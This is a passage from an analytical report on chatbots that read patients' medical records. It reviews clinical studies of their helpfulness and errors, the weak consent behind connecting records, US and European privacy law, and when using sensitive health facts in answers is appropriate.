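Time errors fell by 98%. Invented and misattributed facts fell by 60% according to these counts, although the paper's discussion gives 89%. Rewriting also introduced a few faults, including unclear reasoning in three answers where the rater had found none before.

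This test is weak because the same AI rater found the faults and judged the repairs. If the rater overlooked an error in the original answer, the error was not counted and the critic was not prompted to fix it. A rewrite could also pass by leaving out the date the rater had objected to, without giving the patient the right one. Sayres and colleagues present the procedure as evidence that automatic repair is possible, not as a finished safeguard. Clinicians would need to score the rewritten answers to show whether they were safer.

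### A trial with dialysis patients

Google's raters judged answers on behalf of patients who never saw them. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs*, gave chatbots to patients with chronic kidney disease. All were on dialysis, which removes waste and excess fluid from the blood when the kidneys no longer can. These patients have to limit potassium, phosphorus, salt and fluids, and they take 10 to 12 medicines a day on average, so general dietary advice often doesn't suit them.

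The researchers randomly assigned 45 patients at three South Korean hospitals to a personalised chatbot, a general chatbot or standard care for four weeks. Both chatbots used GPT-4o and looked up passages from the same kidney-care guidelines before answering. The personalised one also used the patient's test results, illnesses and medicines. Researchers collected this information at enrolment, and patients could upload laboratory reports and prescriptions for software to read. The chatbot did not connect to the hospital's record system.

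When asked "Can I eat bananas?", the general chatbot warned that bananas are high in potassium and that people with kidney disease should limit them. The personalised chatbot asked for a recent potassium result if it didn't have one. When the patient supplied a high reading, it advised against bananas and suggested alternatives with portion sizes.

The main outcome was how much more information patients felt they needed about their medicines, diet and test results, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (urgent). Forty-two patients completed the trial, 14 in each group.

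| Information need after four weeks | Personalised chatbot | General chatbot | Standard care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 2.93 | 3.86 | 3.71 |
| Diet | 2.93 | 3.86 | 3.57 |
| Test results and symptoms | 3.43 | 3.93 | 3.71 |

Users of the personalised chatbot felt less need for information about medicines and diet than users of the general one. The average difference was 0.86 standard deviations for both topics, conventionally a large effect, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 1.63, so the true effect could be very large or close to zero. They also reported less need than people receiving standard care, by 0.64 standard deviations for medicines and 0.54 for diet, but neither difference was statistically significant. The groups did not differ significantly on test results or symptoms.

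The starting scores complicate the comparison. Patients in the personalised group started with a greater need for information about medicines (3.8) than those in the general group (2.9), and over four weeks the two groups' scores almost swapped. Hwang and colleagues adjusted for starting scores, but unusually high and low scores in small groups tend to move back towards the average whatever the treatment. The two significant results also aren't independent, since patients tended to rate their needs for medicines and diet alike.

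Patients could also feel less need for information after a confident but mistaken answer, so this feeling doesn't show that the advice was correct. The trial found no significant differences in knowledge of kidney disease, confidence in managing it, or adherence to medicines, diet and fluid limits. Patients trusted the two chatbots about equally and gave their information similar ratings.

In interviews with nine participants, one user of the general chatbot said they got tailored answers by mentioning dialysis before each question, but would have preferred the chatbot to know already. Another, who asked 89 questions, said many answers were too general and needed follow-up. A record may therefore spare patients some repetition, even when they could supply the facts themselves. Patients who had been on dialysis for years got less from either chatbot because they already knew much of what it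 told them.

Hwang and colleagues designed the study as a pilot, and estimate that a trial with 50 to 55 patients per group could properly test the comparison with standard care. A larger trial might also separate the effect of the patient's data from that of the safety rules. The personalised chatbot could withhold an answer until it received a missing test result, which may have mattered as much as the data.

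### An assistant inside the record system in Kenya

The largest studies in real clinics come from Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its assistant for clinicians, AI Consult, works inside the clinics' record system. It reads what the clinician enters during the current visit, such as symptoms, vital signs, test results, diagnosis and prescriptions, and comments on possible mistakes. The studies compare clinicians who had the assistant with clinicians who did not, so they can't show how much of any benefit came from giving the AI this part of the record.

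*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examined 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given about half of its clinical officers access to the assistant. Clinical officers deliver most primary care in Kenya. They are not doctors, but have completed three years of training and an internship. Each time an officer finished a section of the notes, GPT-4o checked it and returned a green, yellow or red signal. Officers had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but could then ignore it.

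Physicians reviewed notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the AI Consult assistant. During the main study period, officers with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They avoided one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14.

Those results also depended on managers coaching officers and tracking unresolved red alerts. In the first month, before this began, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Officers with the assistant also wrote longer notes. Since the physicians judged each visit from its notes, some of the improvement may reflect better documentation of care that patients would have received anyway. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

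Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the visits. As in Google's experiment, the AI raters mostly found larger benefits than the human experts did, including 19% to 22% fewer treatment errors. The researchers suggest that because officers using AI Consult wrote their notes for a language model to check, another language model might rate those notes more favourably.

Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose officers had the assistant did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' behaviour may also be a poor measure of the quality of care, since those who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%).

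### Whether patients had better outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial designed to measure patient outcomes. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which supported the trial, describes it as one of the first to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes.

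The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the estimated failure rate was lower with the assistant, but the result was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could not rule out a modest benefit.

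The quality of care seemed to improve. An expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits and found appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans more often in the AI group. The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice completely in only about a fifth of these cases and partly in more than half, which may have limited any effect on patients' health.

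The two Kenyan studies also included few of the people for whom a full record should matter most. In the trial, only 1.5% of patients were over 55, and most patients had an infection or fever. The earlier study left out patients in Penda's programme for long-term blood pressure care. The important fact about an older person with heart failure and kidney disease may be in a letter from two years ago, whereas the current visit's notes may hold nearly everything the assistant needs for someone with a sore throat and no other illness.

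### When clinicians act on bad advice

An assistant's mistakes can do harm only if someone acts on them, and a safety review of an earlier version of AI Consult suggests that clinicians often do. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians examine 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when officers had to press a button to request advice.

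The physicians found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 cases (7.8%), most often an unsuitable medicine or a missed alternative diagnosis. They considered 37 of these a major safety concern. The officer's final notes fully or partly reflected this advice in 67 of the 115 cases. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed as a result.

The assistant also helped to remove or reduce risks in 118 of the 547 cases where the officers' original notes contained safety concerns. Officers therefore took up harmful advice more readily than they used the assistant to correct their own mistakes.

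Invented or clinically inaccurate content appeared in 50 responses (3.4%). In some, the model misread the clinic's shorthand, for example taking "FGC", which the officer used for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision. In another, it stated that a patient had no signs of dehydration, although the officer had recorded nothing about hydration. These mistakes resemble those in Google's experiment, even though the model was reading notes from a single visit rather than from several years.

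### Helpfulness, safety and health outcomes

There is evidence that giving the model a patient's record makes its advice more helpful. Clinicians preferred answers written with a record, and a short profile was enough to produce the improvement they saw. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the clinicians knew what the answers written without a record had left out.

The evidence on whether a record makes the advice safer is inconclusive. With a record, the model can warn about hazards it would otherwise miss, but it also gets dates wrong, invents results and gives too much weight to old diagnoses. No study here has counted, on the same scale, the dangerous errors a record prevents and those it introduces.

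None of these studies has shown that access to a record improves health. The dialysis trial measured patients' sense of what they still needed to know, and the Kenyan trial tested an entire assistant. A direct test would give every patient the same model and instructions but connect records for only half. The Kenyan researchers estimated that detecting a modest change in hospital admissions or deaths in primary care would take more than 100,000 patients. A trial among people with several long-term illnesses could be smaller, because a larger share of them would be admitted to hospital during the study.

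## Obtaining valid consent and meeting privacy law

A patient who links a record to a chatbot gives up some privacy for advice that is probably more helpful but may be no safer. Companies leave patients to make that choice on a permission screen. Whether tapping "Allow" is valid consent depends on both ethics and law, and US and European law treat it very differently.

### What valid consent requires

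In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp separated two meanings of consent. A person can knowingly and freely authorise something, or can complete the steps that an institution's rules demand, such as signing a form. Someone who signs without reading has done the second without the first. For a patient record, consent in the fuller sense needs four things:

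- **Understanding**: the person knows which data the company will receive, who else may see it and what could go wrong. They don't need to know how a language model works, but they do need to know whether medical privacy law will still protect the data.
- **Free choice**: they can refuse without losing something they need. A patient whose clinic answered questions only through a chatbot would have little choice.
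- **A specific purpose**: agreeing to one use doesn't cover others. Someone who wants a cholesterol result explained hasn't agreed to see advertisements for statins.
- **The ability to withdraw**: they can change their mind later, about as easily as they agreed, and the company then stops using the data.

### Testing OpenAI's permission flow

Under the July 2026 terms for Health in ChatGPT, users could approve each use of a connected record or choose "always". OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models, the general models behind its products, on connected records or on conversations that used them, and not to target advertisements with either. Both promises applied regardless of the user's training setting for ordinary chats. When a user disconnected a source, OpenAI removed its synced copy within 30 days, but chats that already contained details from the record stayed until the user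 deleted them.

These terms gave people a good deal of free choice. People could ask ChatGPT about their health without connecting anything, and could choose which accounts to link. For Apple Health, they could also choose which categories of data to share. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* describes no such choice for medical records, so whether someone could leave out psychiatric notes, for example, would depend on the hospital's own consent screen.

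Asking each time also tied the permission to a specific purpose, answering the question the user had just typed. But someone who chose "always" while asking about a blood test had agreed to every later use as well.

Disconnecting a hospital from ChatGPT removes only some of a patient's data. If the patient had asked for a summary of their medicines, OpenAI deletes the synced list, but the summary remains in the chat. ChatGPT can also save memories, which are notes for personalising later chats, from conversations that use the record, though not directly from the record. To remove everything, the patient would have to disconnect the hospital, delete the chats and check the memories.

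Within four months of the launch, OpenAI had changed two of the terms.

| Term | July 2026 | After the September and November changes |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to use the record | ChatGPT asks each time unless the user chooses "always" | New connections follow the user's general plugin setting, which starts at "Allow low-risk actions" |
| Training on synced records | No | No |
| Training on chats that use the record | No, whatever the user's settings | Depends on the user's settings |
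| Disconnecting a source | OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days; chats stay until the user deletes them | The same |

The September change affected new connections through plugins, the add-ons that link ChatGPT to outside data and services. The help page lists the default, "Allow low-risk actions", after "Always ask" and "Allow read actions", and marks only "Allow all actions" as elevated risk. It does not define a low-risk action, but the default probably lets ChatGPT read the record without asking. A new user who wants to be asked each time has to find and change the setting.

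The November change matters more. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, still promises not to train on synced data, but it now lets the company use conversations that refer to that data, and content derived from it, to improve its models if the user's settings permit. A diagnosis that ChatGPT repeats from the record could therefore enter the training data. Model improvement has generally been on by default for personal ChatGPT accounts. Turning it off prevents future use but can't readily remove what a model has already learned. On advertising, the new notice mentions only synced data, whereas the July promise also covered conversations that refer to it.

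People who connected their records in July therefore did so on a promise that no longer holds. OpenAI had loosened its protections before that, too. In January, it still kept health conversations in a separate compartment. OpenAI commits to publishing each new version of the notice, but says only that it "may" tell users about material changes in another way, such as by email, so someone who doesn't revisit the page could miss the change.

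The range of uses has also grown. *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI extended Health to Dots, its proactive assistant, which can use connected health data for reminders and suggestions. A patient who linked a record to have test results explained might welcome a reminder about a repeat blood test, but they had a different use in mind when they linked it.

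### What users understand

Jordan Dale, the chief health AI officer at Houston Methodist Hospital, supports patients' use of these tools but says that very few consumers read the policies on training and storage. In *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026), Dale also says that social media has desensitised people to the risk.

Survey evidence supports that view. Joseph Turow and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania gave about 2,000 US adults 17 true-or-false statements about how companies handle personal data (*Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, 2023). About 77% got nine or fewer right, and 82% did not know that the US health privacy law, HIPAA, doesn't stop apps from selling data about their users' health to marketers.

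That survey came before chatbots could connect to patient records, and people who choose to link their records may know more than average. Still, it found a large gap in knowledge, and surveys of attitudes can't make up for that. Most of the health users in the Pew survey described earlier were at least somewhat comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, but some may feel comfortable because they believe HIPAA applies.

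### Following a record from hospital to chatbot

A patient with heart failure who takes warfarin may want to ask ChatGPT about painkillers. The diagnosis and prescription start out in a hospital's record system, where HIPAA protects them. The hospital may use them to treat the patient, send bills and run its services without asking permission each time. But it needs the patient's written authorisation to sell them or use them for most marketing.

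HIPAA also entitles patients to a copy of their records. The later 21st Century Cures Act lets them move their electronic records into an app they choose. Paubox's *ChatGPT Health launches nationwide but medical records not HIPAA protected* explains that b.well relies on this right to bring records into ChatGPT. The records can come from hospitals that use Epic or Oracle Health, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Under federal guidance, a hospital can't refuse the transfer just because it distrusts the app's privacy practices.

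HIPAA stops protecting the copy once it reaches OpenAI, though it still protects the hospital's original. HIPAA binds only healthcare providers, health insurers, the clearinghouses that process insurance claims, and their contractors. A company that receives data from a patient in order to serve that patient is usually none of these. The Petrie-Flom Center's *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone* gives the example of a prescription list, which HIPAA protects at the pharmacy but not in the app where the same person looked for a discount coupon.

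OpenAI does not describe the consumer product as HIPAA compliant, as Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) noted at the first launch.

Dale asks patients to walk him through their chats when a chatbot's diagnosis differs from a clinician's. If a doctor then copied part of the chat into the hospital's notes, HIPAA would again apply, covering the new entry but not the original chat.

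### What the FTC and the states cover

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive people about their data. In 2023 the discount service GoodRx, which HIPAA did not cover, paid $1.5 million after sharing users' prescriptions and health conditions with Facebook and Google despite promising not to.

That was also the first case under the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule. The rule covers companies outside HIPAA that keep personal health records, which are electronic records that the individual controls and that can draw on several sources. These companies must tell users, the FTC and sometimes the media about a breach, and sharing data without the user's authorisation counts as a breach. A product that combines hospital records with Apple Health data seems to fit the definition of a personal health record.

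*OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026), a news item from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, reproduces an article arguing that OpenAI's own terms entirely govern the data and that the company can change them at any time. A hospital, the article says, can't sell a diagnosis to an advertiser. The contrast is slightly overstated, because OpenAI says it does not sell users' data, and the FTC could act if it broke that promise. But the protection depends heavily on the promise, which a company can weaken in future.

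Companies also face limits on changing their privacy promises. In a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, an educational publisher, the FTC treated it as unfair to apply a looser privacy policy to data collected under a stricter one. If OpenAI used only chats from after 19 November, users would at least have had formal notice. Using chats from July would be harder to defend, and it is unclear from the notice whether the change covers them.

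Some state laws go further. OpenAI acknowledges that some information it receives may be "Consumer Health Data" under Washington's My Health My Data Act and a similar Nevada law. The Washington act lets a company collect health data only if the data is necessary for a service the person has requested, or if the person consents to collection for a specified purpose. The company needs separate consent to share the data for other purposes, and a signed authorisation to sell it. People can ask the company to delete their data, and can sue over violations.

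The Washington act defines consent as a clear, voluntary act of opting in, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count. Reading a record to answer the patient's question is plainly part of the service requested. Training a future model on the conversation is harder to describe as part of that service, and a user who never opened a setting hardly seems to have opted in through it. A court would have to decide both points. Nevada's law has similar consent rules but does not let individuals sue.

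### A hospital's own assistant

When a hospital gives a company a patient's diagnosis, the rules can be quite different depending on which of the company's products receives it. OpenAI offers a HIPAA contract, known as a business associate agreement, for ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for health organisations, but not for the consumer version of ChatGPT.

The contract lets OpenAI use the hospital's records only as its terms and HIPAA allow, and requires OpenAI to secure them and report breaches to the hospital. US regulators can penalise OpenAI directly for violating HIPAA. For uses other than treatment, HIPAA generally requires the hospital and its contractors to limit the information they use or share to the minimum necessary.

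But the hospital usually doesn't need to ask the patient, because HIPAA allows it to use records for treatment without consent. This includes using a contractor's software to summarise a chart before an appointment. A patient could therefore have clicked through several permission screens for the less protected copy of their record and none for the hospital's better protected copy. In hospitals, patients are protected mostly by the duties of whoever holds the record, and they don't have to understand those duties to benefit from them.

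### Whether courts can obtain health chats

US courts can order a company to hand over chatbot conversations, including those about health. In its privacy notice, OpenAI reserves the right to disclose data, including data from connected accounts, to comply with a legal obligation.

In one copyright case, news organisations suing OpenAI used such an order to obtain millions of ChatGPT logs, including some from temporary chats that OpenAI was supposed to delete after 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). The New York court required OpenAI to remove identifying details first, but an unusual illness and a home town can sometimes identify a person without a name. The case also shows that a court order to keep evidence overrides a company's deletion schedule.

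Courts can order hospitals to hand over records too, and HIPAA allows hospitals to comply. If a hospital receives only a lawyer's subpoena, it generally first needs assurance that someone has tried to notify the patient or to obtain a court order protecting the information. Those conditions don't apply to the copy held by a chatbot company. Many states also let patients keep conversations with their doctor out of court, with exceptions, but this privilege probably doesn't cover conversations with a chatbot. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for a comparable privilege for sensitive conversations with AI.

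A chat may also reveal more than the record. The record might list a pregnancy test, while the chat contains the patient's questions about ending the pregnancy. Axios considered the risk especially serious for people seeking reproductive or gender-affirming care, which some states restrict. In 2024 the US health department, HHS, gave reproductive health information in medical records extra protection. The rule did not cover consumer chatbots, and a federal judge in Texas struck it down nationwide in June 2025.

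### The bill to extend privacy law to apps

Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate health committee, introduced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act (S. 3097) in November 2025 to protect health information held by companies outside HIPAA. The committee approved a rewritten version by 22 votes to 0 on 30 July 2026. Cassidy reported it to the full Senate on 4 August, according to the official record, U.S. Congress' *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (2026).

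The bill went onto the Senate's calendar the same day. That is the last step recorded in *S 3097*, a listing by the International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans based on congressional data, which shows no vote by the full Senate or the House. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and a member would have to introduce it again.

Under the bill, people could see, correct and move the health data a company holds about them, and could have it deleted within 30 days. Companies could collect and keep only what was reasonably necessary, and would need written authorisation to sell the data or use it for marketing. They could give it to a government agency only under a warrant, subpoena or similar legal process, so courts could still compel disclosure. Individuals could not sue. Stronger state laws such as Washington's would remain in force.

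HHS would have 18 months to write the rules, which would contain most of the detail, so even if the bill became law this month, companies might not know their exact duties until mid-2028. The Petrie-Flom Center expects the agencies to write narrow rules because they will anticipate lawsuits. One set of rules would cover how much health data companies may use to train, test and run AI models.

The rewriting also removed a duty to tell patients when HIPAA no longer protects the records they have sent to a company, and to explain how the company might pass them on. The duty appears in the Senate HELP Committee's *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, a summary that matches the original bill. Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026), a law firm's analysis, found that it is missing from the version the committee approved. It would have addressed the misunderstanding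 that most people in the Pennsylvania survey shared. The new version strengthens other protections, including limits on how long companies keep data, and those would help patients who never read a notice.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects health data whoever holds it. It places this data in a "special category" that organisations may not process unless an exception applies. For a consumer chatbot, the obvious exception is explicit consent, meaning the person expressly agrees to a stated use. A hospital can instead rely on an exception for providing care under a duty of confidentiality, so its clinicians don't need explicit consent under the GDPR each time they open a record. Hospitals still have to tell patients how they use the data.

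The GDPR makes all four conditions of valid consent legal requirements. Consent must be informed, freely given, specific and as easy to withdraw as to give. The company must be able to prove that the person agreed. Separate purposes generally need separate consent, so consent to have a blood test explained would not cover using the data to train a model.

OpenAI's July prompt, which asked before each use, arguably met the standard for using records to answer questions, provided the screen explained the use clearly. The later default is more doubtful because the EU's highest court ruled in 2019, in a case about the advertising company Planet49, that a pre-ticked box is not consent. OpenAI could reply that users already agreed when they connected their records. That might justify reading a record to answer a health question, but it would be a weaker basis for using the resulting conversation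 in training.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU, including special protection for health data. A company that relies on consent to use this data must still get explicit consent. Clinicians owe patients a separate duty of confidence. They can usually share information with colleagues for the patient's own care without asking again, but this doesn't let them pass it to a consumer chatbot.

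A newer EU law, the European Health Data Space, will make records easier to obtain. It entered into force in March 2025 and takes effect in stages. From March 2029, patients across the EU should be able to view and download summaries of their record and their prescriptions, free and in a common format. Test results, scans and hospital discharge reports follow in March 2031. A chatbot company would still need valid consent or another legal basis under the GDPR to use these records.

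Europeans cannot yet link their medical records to ChatGPT. On 27 November, the feature was still limited to US users, and Faisal found no release date for other countries. The other companies' record connections are also limited to US users. Europeans can still paste a test result into a chatbot, and the GDPR applies to what the company does with it.

### The patient's right to share and the limits of a click

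There is a strong case for letting patients send their records wherever they like. The information is about them, and adults already make riskier decisions about their health, such as refusing surgery. They can also show a diagnosis to a neighbour or publish it online. Letting hospitals veto apps would also help them hold on to patients, since changing doctors is harder when records are hard to move.

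People with complicated histories may benefit most. OpenAI's launch announcement quotes an early user with several overlapping illnesses who used ChatGPT to turn disconnected surgery notes and scan reports into a timeline for a physical therapist. OpenAI chose the example, but the need is fairly common. Dale points out that a new patient may wait weeks or months for a family doctor, and that chatbots can explain a scan report in plain language in the meantime.

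Making records harder to connect might not protect privacy, because many people already upload their test results or doctors' notes themselves, as the KFF survey showed. Under the July terms, pasted results had less protection than connected ones, because chats that didn't use a connected record followed the user's ordinary training setting. A patient who gave up on a complicated permission process and pasted the same results would therefore have had less privacy protection.

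The original Senate bill would have added such an obstacle. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, it required a formal authorisation whenever patients sent records to a third party for reasons other than treatment, payment or healthcare operations, and let states set fees for the transfer. Patients would have had another form to sign, but it would not have made recipients more careful.

One argument against relying on a click for consent is that patients can do little with the information on the screen. Even a careful reader can only accept the terms or do without the service, and can't foresee later uses of their data. Someone who read every word in July would have learned that OpenAI did not train on conversations about the record, but that was no longer true by the end of November. Sara Geoghegan, senior counsel at EPIC, regards the loss of HIPAA protection itself as dangerous, and a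 patient who doesn't know about that loss can't weigh it.

These two positions conflict less than they appear to. Patients can have the right to send a record without giving the recipient the right to use it in every way the recipient's terms allow. A click made in response to a clear question can justify using a medicine list to answer that question. The click is much weaker evidence that the patient agreed to indefinite storage or model training. The law could let patients decide whether to send their records while limiting the other uses directly, as the Washington act partly does.

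Direct limits can also block a choice that someone has thought through. For example, a patient with a rare disease might want developers to train on their conversations in the hope that others get better answers. A separate training setting, off by default, would let such patients opt in without enrolling everyone else.

Companies could improve the rest of the process without waiting for Congress. Before patients sign in to the hospital's portal, companies could tell them in one sentence that HIPAA will not protect their copy of the record. They could also provide a single control that deletes the synced record and the chats and memories that came from it. Before using the data in a new way, they could ask again and keep the old terms for anyone who doesn't answer. Asking before every reply would be a mistake, because people soon learn to tap "always".

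## Uses of the record that consent does not justify

Suppose a patient has read the terms, connected their hospital record to ChatGPT and chosen "always". If an answer about a holiday then mentioned a past abortion, most people would think something had gone wrong, despite the patient's consent.

### Privacy as appropriate flow

In the influential paper *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) argued that a use of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which people shared it. For example, a patient tells a doctor about a miscarriage to get treatment. Telling a specialist fits that purpose, but telling the patient's employer does not. Privacy in this sense differs from secrecy, since much sharing is appropriate.

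Judging a flow of information requires knowing whom it is about, who sends and receives it, what type of information it is, and under what condition it is shared. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, treats consent as one of many such conditions, alongside confidentiality and legal compulsion. Nissenbaum's earlier essay, *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), argues that clearer privacy notices can't fix the problems with consent, and that each setting needs its own limits on what companies may collect and share.

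Established norms can be mistaken, and a new practice may be better. Nissenbaum initially favours the old norm, then compares the two by their effects on the people involved, by wider values such as fairness, and by the purposes of the setting. In health care, confidentiality spares patients embarrassment and discrimination. It also protects health, because people who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or avoid care, which can endanger others too. Protecting health can also justify sharing information against a patient's wishes, as when a doctor reports an infectious disease to public health officials.

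### The record in everyday chats

When ChatGPT uses a medical record to suggest a restaurant, the patient, the company and the information may be the same as when it explains a blood test. Only the use differs, and use is not one of Nissenbaum's five features. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged adding it, and by 2019 Nissenbaum was increasingly persuaded. Chatbots that read medical records strengthen the case for doing so.

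In January 2026, OpenAI presented the separate Health area as a protection for sensitive information. By July it saw the separation as an obstacle, because testers mostly discussed their health elsewhere. A member of its product team said the arrangement "really wasn't working", according to Fierce Healthcare. As an example of using health information in other chats, OpenAI describes allowing for a recent injury when someone plans a weekend with their family. Before the change, a critic quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?* had argued that the separation between health data and memories from other chats needed to be "airtight", especially as OpenAI explored advertising.

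Testers discussed their health outside the Health area, but this doesn't show that they wanted their hospital record consulted there. Someone who mentions a sore knee while planning a hike has chosen to bring up the knee, and may not want the model to look at anything else. Some testers may have stayed outside the Health area to keep their record out of the conversation.

*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 disabled Americans about assistants that remember earlier chats. Seven were glad not to have to explain themselves again, but remembered facts also turned up where people didn't want them. One participant, who had set up a separate diet adviser, asked the ordinary assistant where to have dinner with a friend and was told the choice didn't fit the diet. Another was content for ChatGPT to know about skin problems but might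 not want it to remember questions about "feminine health". A third couldn't imagine minding at all. Twelve interviews can't establish how common each view is, but they suggest that no single default will suit everyone.

The stakes are higher when the model writes to someone else. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes a benchmark called CIMemories, which gives a model an invented person's profile of 100 or more facts and a task such as applying for a bank loan, where medical history doesn't belong. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that the violation rate for individual facts reached 69% on leading models from 2025. OpenAI runs extra checks before ChatGPT sends health information through another plugin, and may ask the user to confirm. Those checks would not catch a letter that the user copies into an email without noticing what it reveals.

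### Three cases

*MedPriv-Bench* (2026), a set of privacy tests for medical answers, points out that a fact a treating doctor needs can be out of place in an answer that doesn't depend on it. The same four questions help distinguish the two situations.

| | Past abortion; question about a trip | Psychiatric diagnosis; question about chest pain | Stomach ulcer; request for a fasting plan |
|---|---|---|---|
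| Is the fact needed for safety? | Almost never | The medicines may be; the diagnosis rarely is | Yes, if the ulcer is active or recent |
| Would the patient expect its use? | No | Some would; others would fear being dismissed | Probably |
| Who else may see the answer? | Travel companions, or anyone who inspects the phone | Whoever is helping, including paramedics | Friends or relatives fasting too |
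| Could a less revealing answer do? | Yes, one that leaves it out | Yes, one that mentions only the medicines | Only in the plan itself, not in the warning |

An uncomplicated abortion years ago has no bearing on flights or vaccinations, so software giving travel advice should not retrieve it. Once the fact is in the model's context, it can affect the answer or end up in the chat history, which a court can obtain. If the abortion was last week and the traveller has a fever or heavy bleeding, they need urgent care before they travel, and the answer can include this without naming the procedure.

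Using a psychiatric diagnosis to advise someone with chest pain can do harm. Pressure in the chest that spreads to the arm or jaw, or comes with breathlessness, calls for an ambulance whatever the person's psychiatric history. But panic attacks also cause chest pain, so a model given a record of panic disorder may suggest breathing exercises. Clinicians make this mistake too, and call it diagnostic overshadowing. It is especially dangerous because people with severe mental illness have more heart disease than the general population. The medicine list is more useful than the diagnosis, since some psychiatric medicines affect the heart. The antipsychotic clozapine, for instance, can inflame the heart muscle, particularly in the first weeks. The model could tell the user to call for help and show the ambulance crew their medicines. This would keep the diagnosis only partly private, because a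 paramedic will know what clozapine is for.

The ulcer is the clearest reason to use the record, because a long fast can aggravate an active ulcer and a bleeding ulcer can kill. A general warning for people with ulcers would not reveal what is in the user's record, but the user might skip it. The model should instead tell the user that their record lists an ulcer and ask whether it has healed. If fasting is reasonable, the model can leave the ulcer out of the written plan so that the user can share the plan without disclosing it.

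### The harm of staying silent

A pharmacist who knows that a customer takes warfarin and sells them ibuprofen without mentioning the interaction has failed them, even if they never asked. A company that invites patients to connect their records takes on a similar duty. Patients may reasonably assume that the chatbot will mention any danger the record shows. Nissenbaum's theory supports giving such warnings, since privately warning a patient about their own illness is an appropriate flow of information.

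Assistants often fail to take account of facts even when the user has told them directly. Five of the people Taheri and colleagues interviewed had told an assistant about a physical constraint that it then ignored. One, who has muscular dystrophy and uses a power wheelchair, said they felt unwell and was advised to "get up and take a walk". Most of the five were merely annoyed, but if an assistant ignored the fact that a user had an ulcer or took a blood thinner, its advice could put them in hospital.

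The duty to warn is strongest where the harm is serious and the patient may not know about it, and it weakens as the warning is repeated. One participant who receives disability benefits kept getting warnings about losing them despite already knowing the rules. The participant suggested a setting for people who are experts in their own condition. Taheri and colleagues would limit this setting to one named condition, so that it doesn't suppress warnings the user still needs.

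A blanket ban on using sensitive categories would also make the software miss dangers. For example, psychiatric history matters when a traveller asks about malaria tablets, because one of them, mefloquine, can cause severe psychiatric reactions and is contraindicated for people with a recent history of depression or psychosis. To catch such risks, the software has to check the record even for some questions whose answers won't mention it. A separate safety check could read the record and pass on only the warning.

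Telling someone other than the patient needs a much stronger justification than telling the patient. If the record lists recent seizures and the user asks for help planning a long drive, the model should tell them not to drive. Reporting them to the licensing authority is harder to justify. Doctors in some places must report such patients, but they have examined the patient, while the model may be relying on an old or mistaken entry.

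### The wish not to know

Some patients have chosen not to learn what their own record contains. A person might have had a genetic test for Huntington's disease, an incurable and fatal inherited brain disorder, and then decided not to hear the result. The Council of Europe's 1997 Oviedo Convention recognises both a right to know one's health information and a wish not to be told. A chatbot could accidentally reveal the result while answering a question about clumsiness or life insurance.

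The argument for telling a patient about a finding is stronger when they can act on it, as with a gene variant that raises the risk of breast cancer and would justify earlier screening. Even then, a clinician is usually better placed to break the news. Asking "Would you like to discuss your genetic result?" reveals that one exists. Companies could instead ask every user, when they connect a record, which kinds of result, if any, they don't want to hear about.

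### People who never agreed

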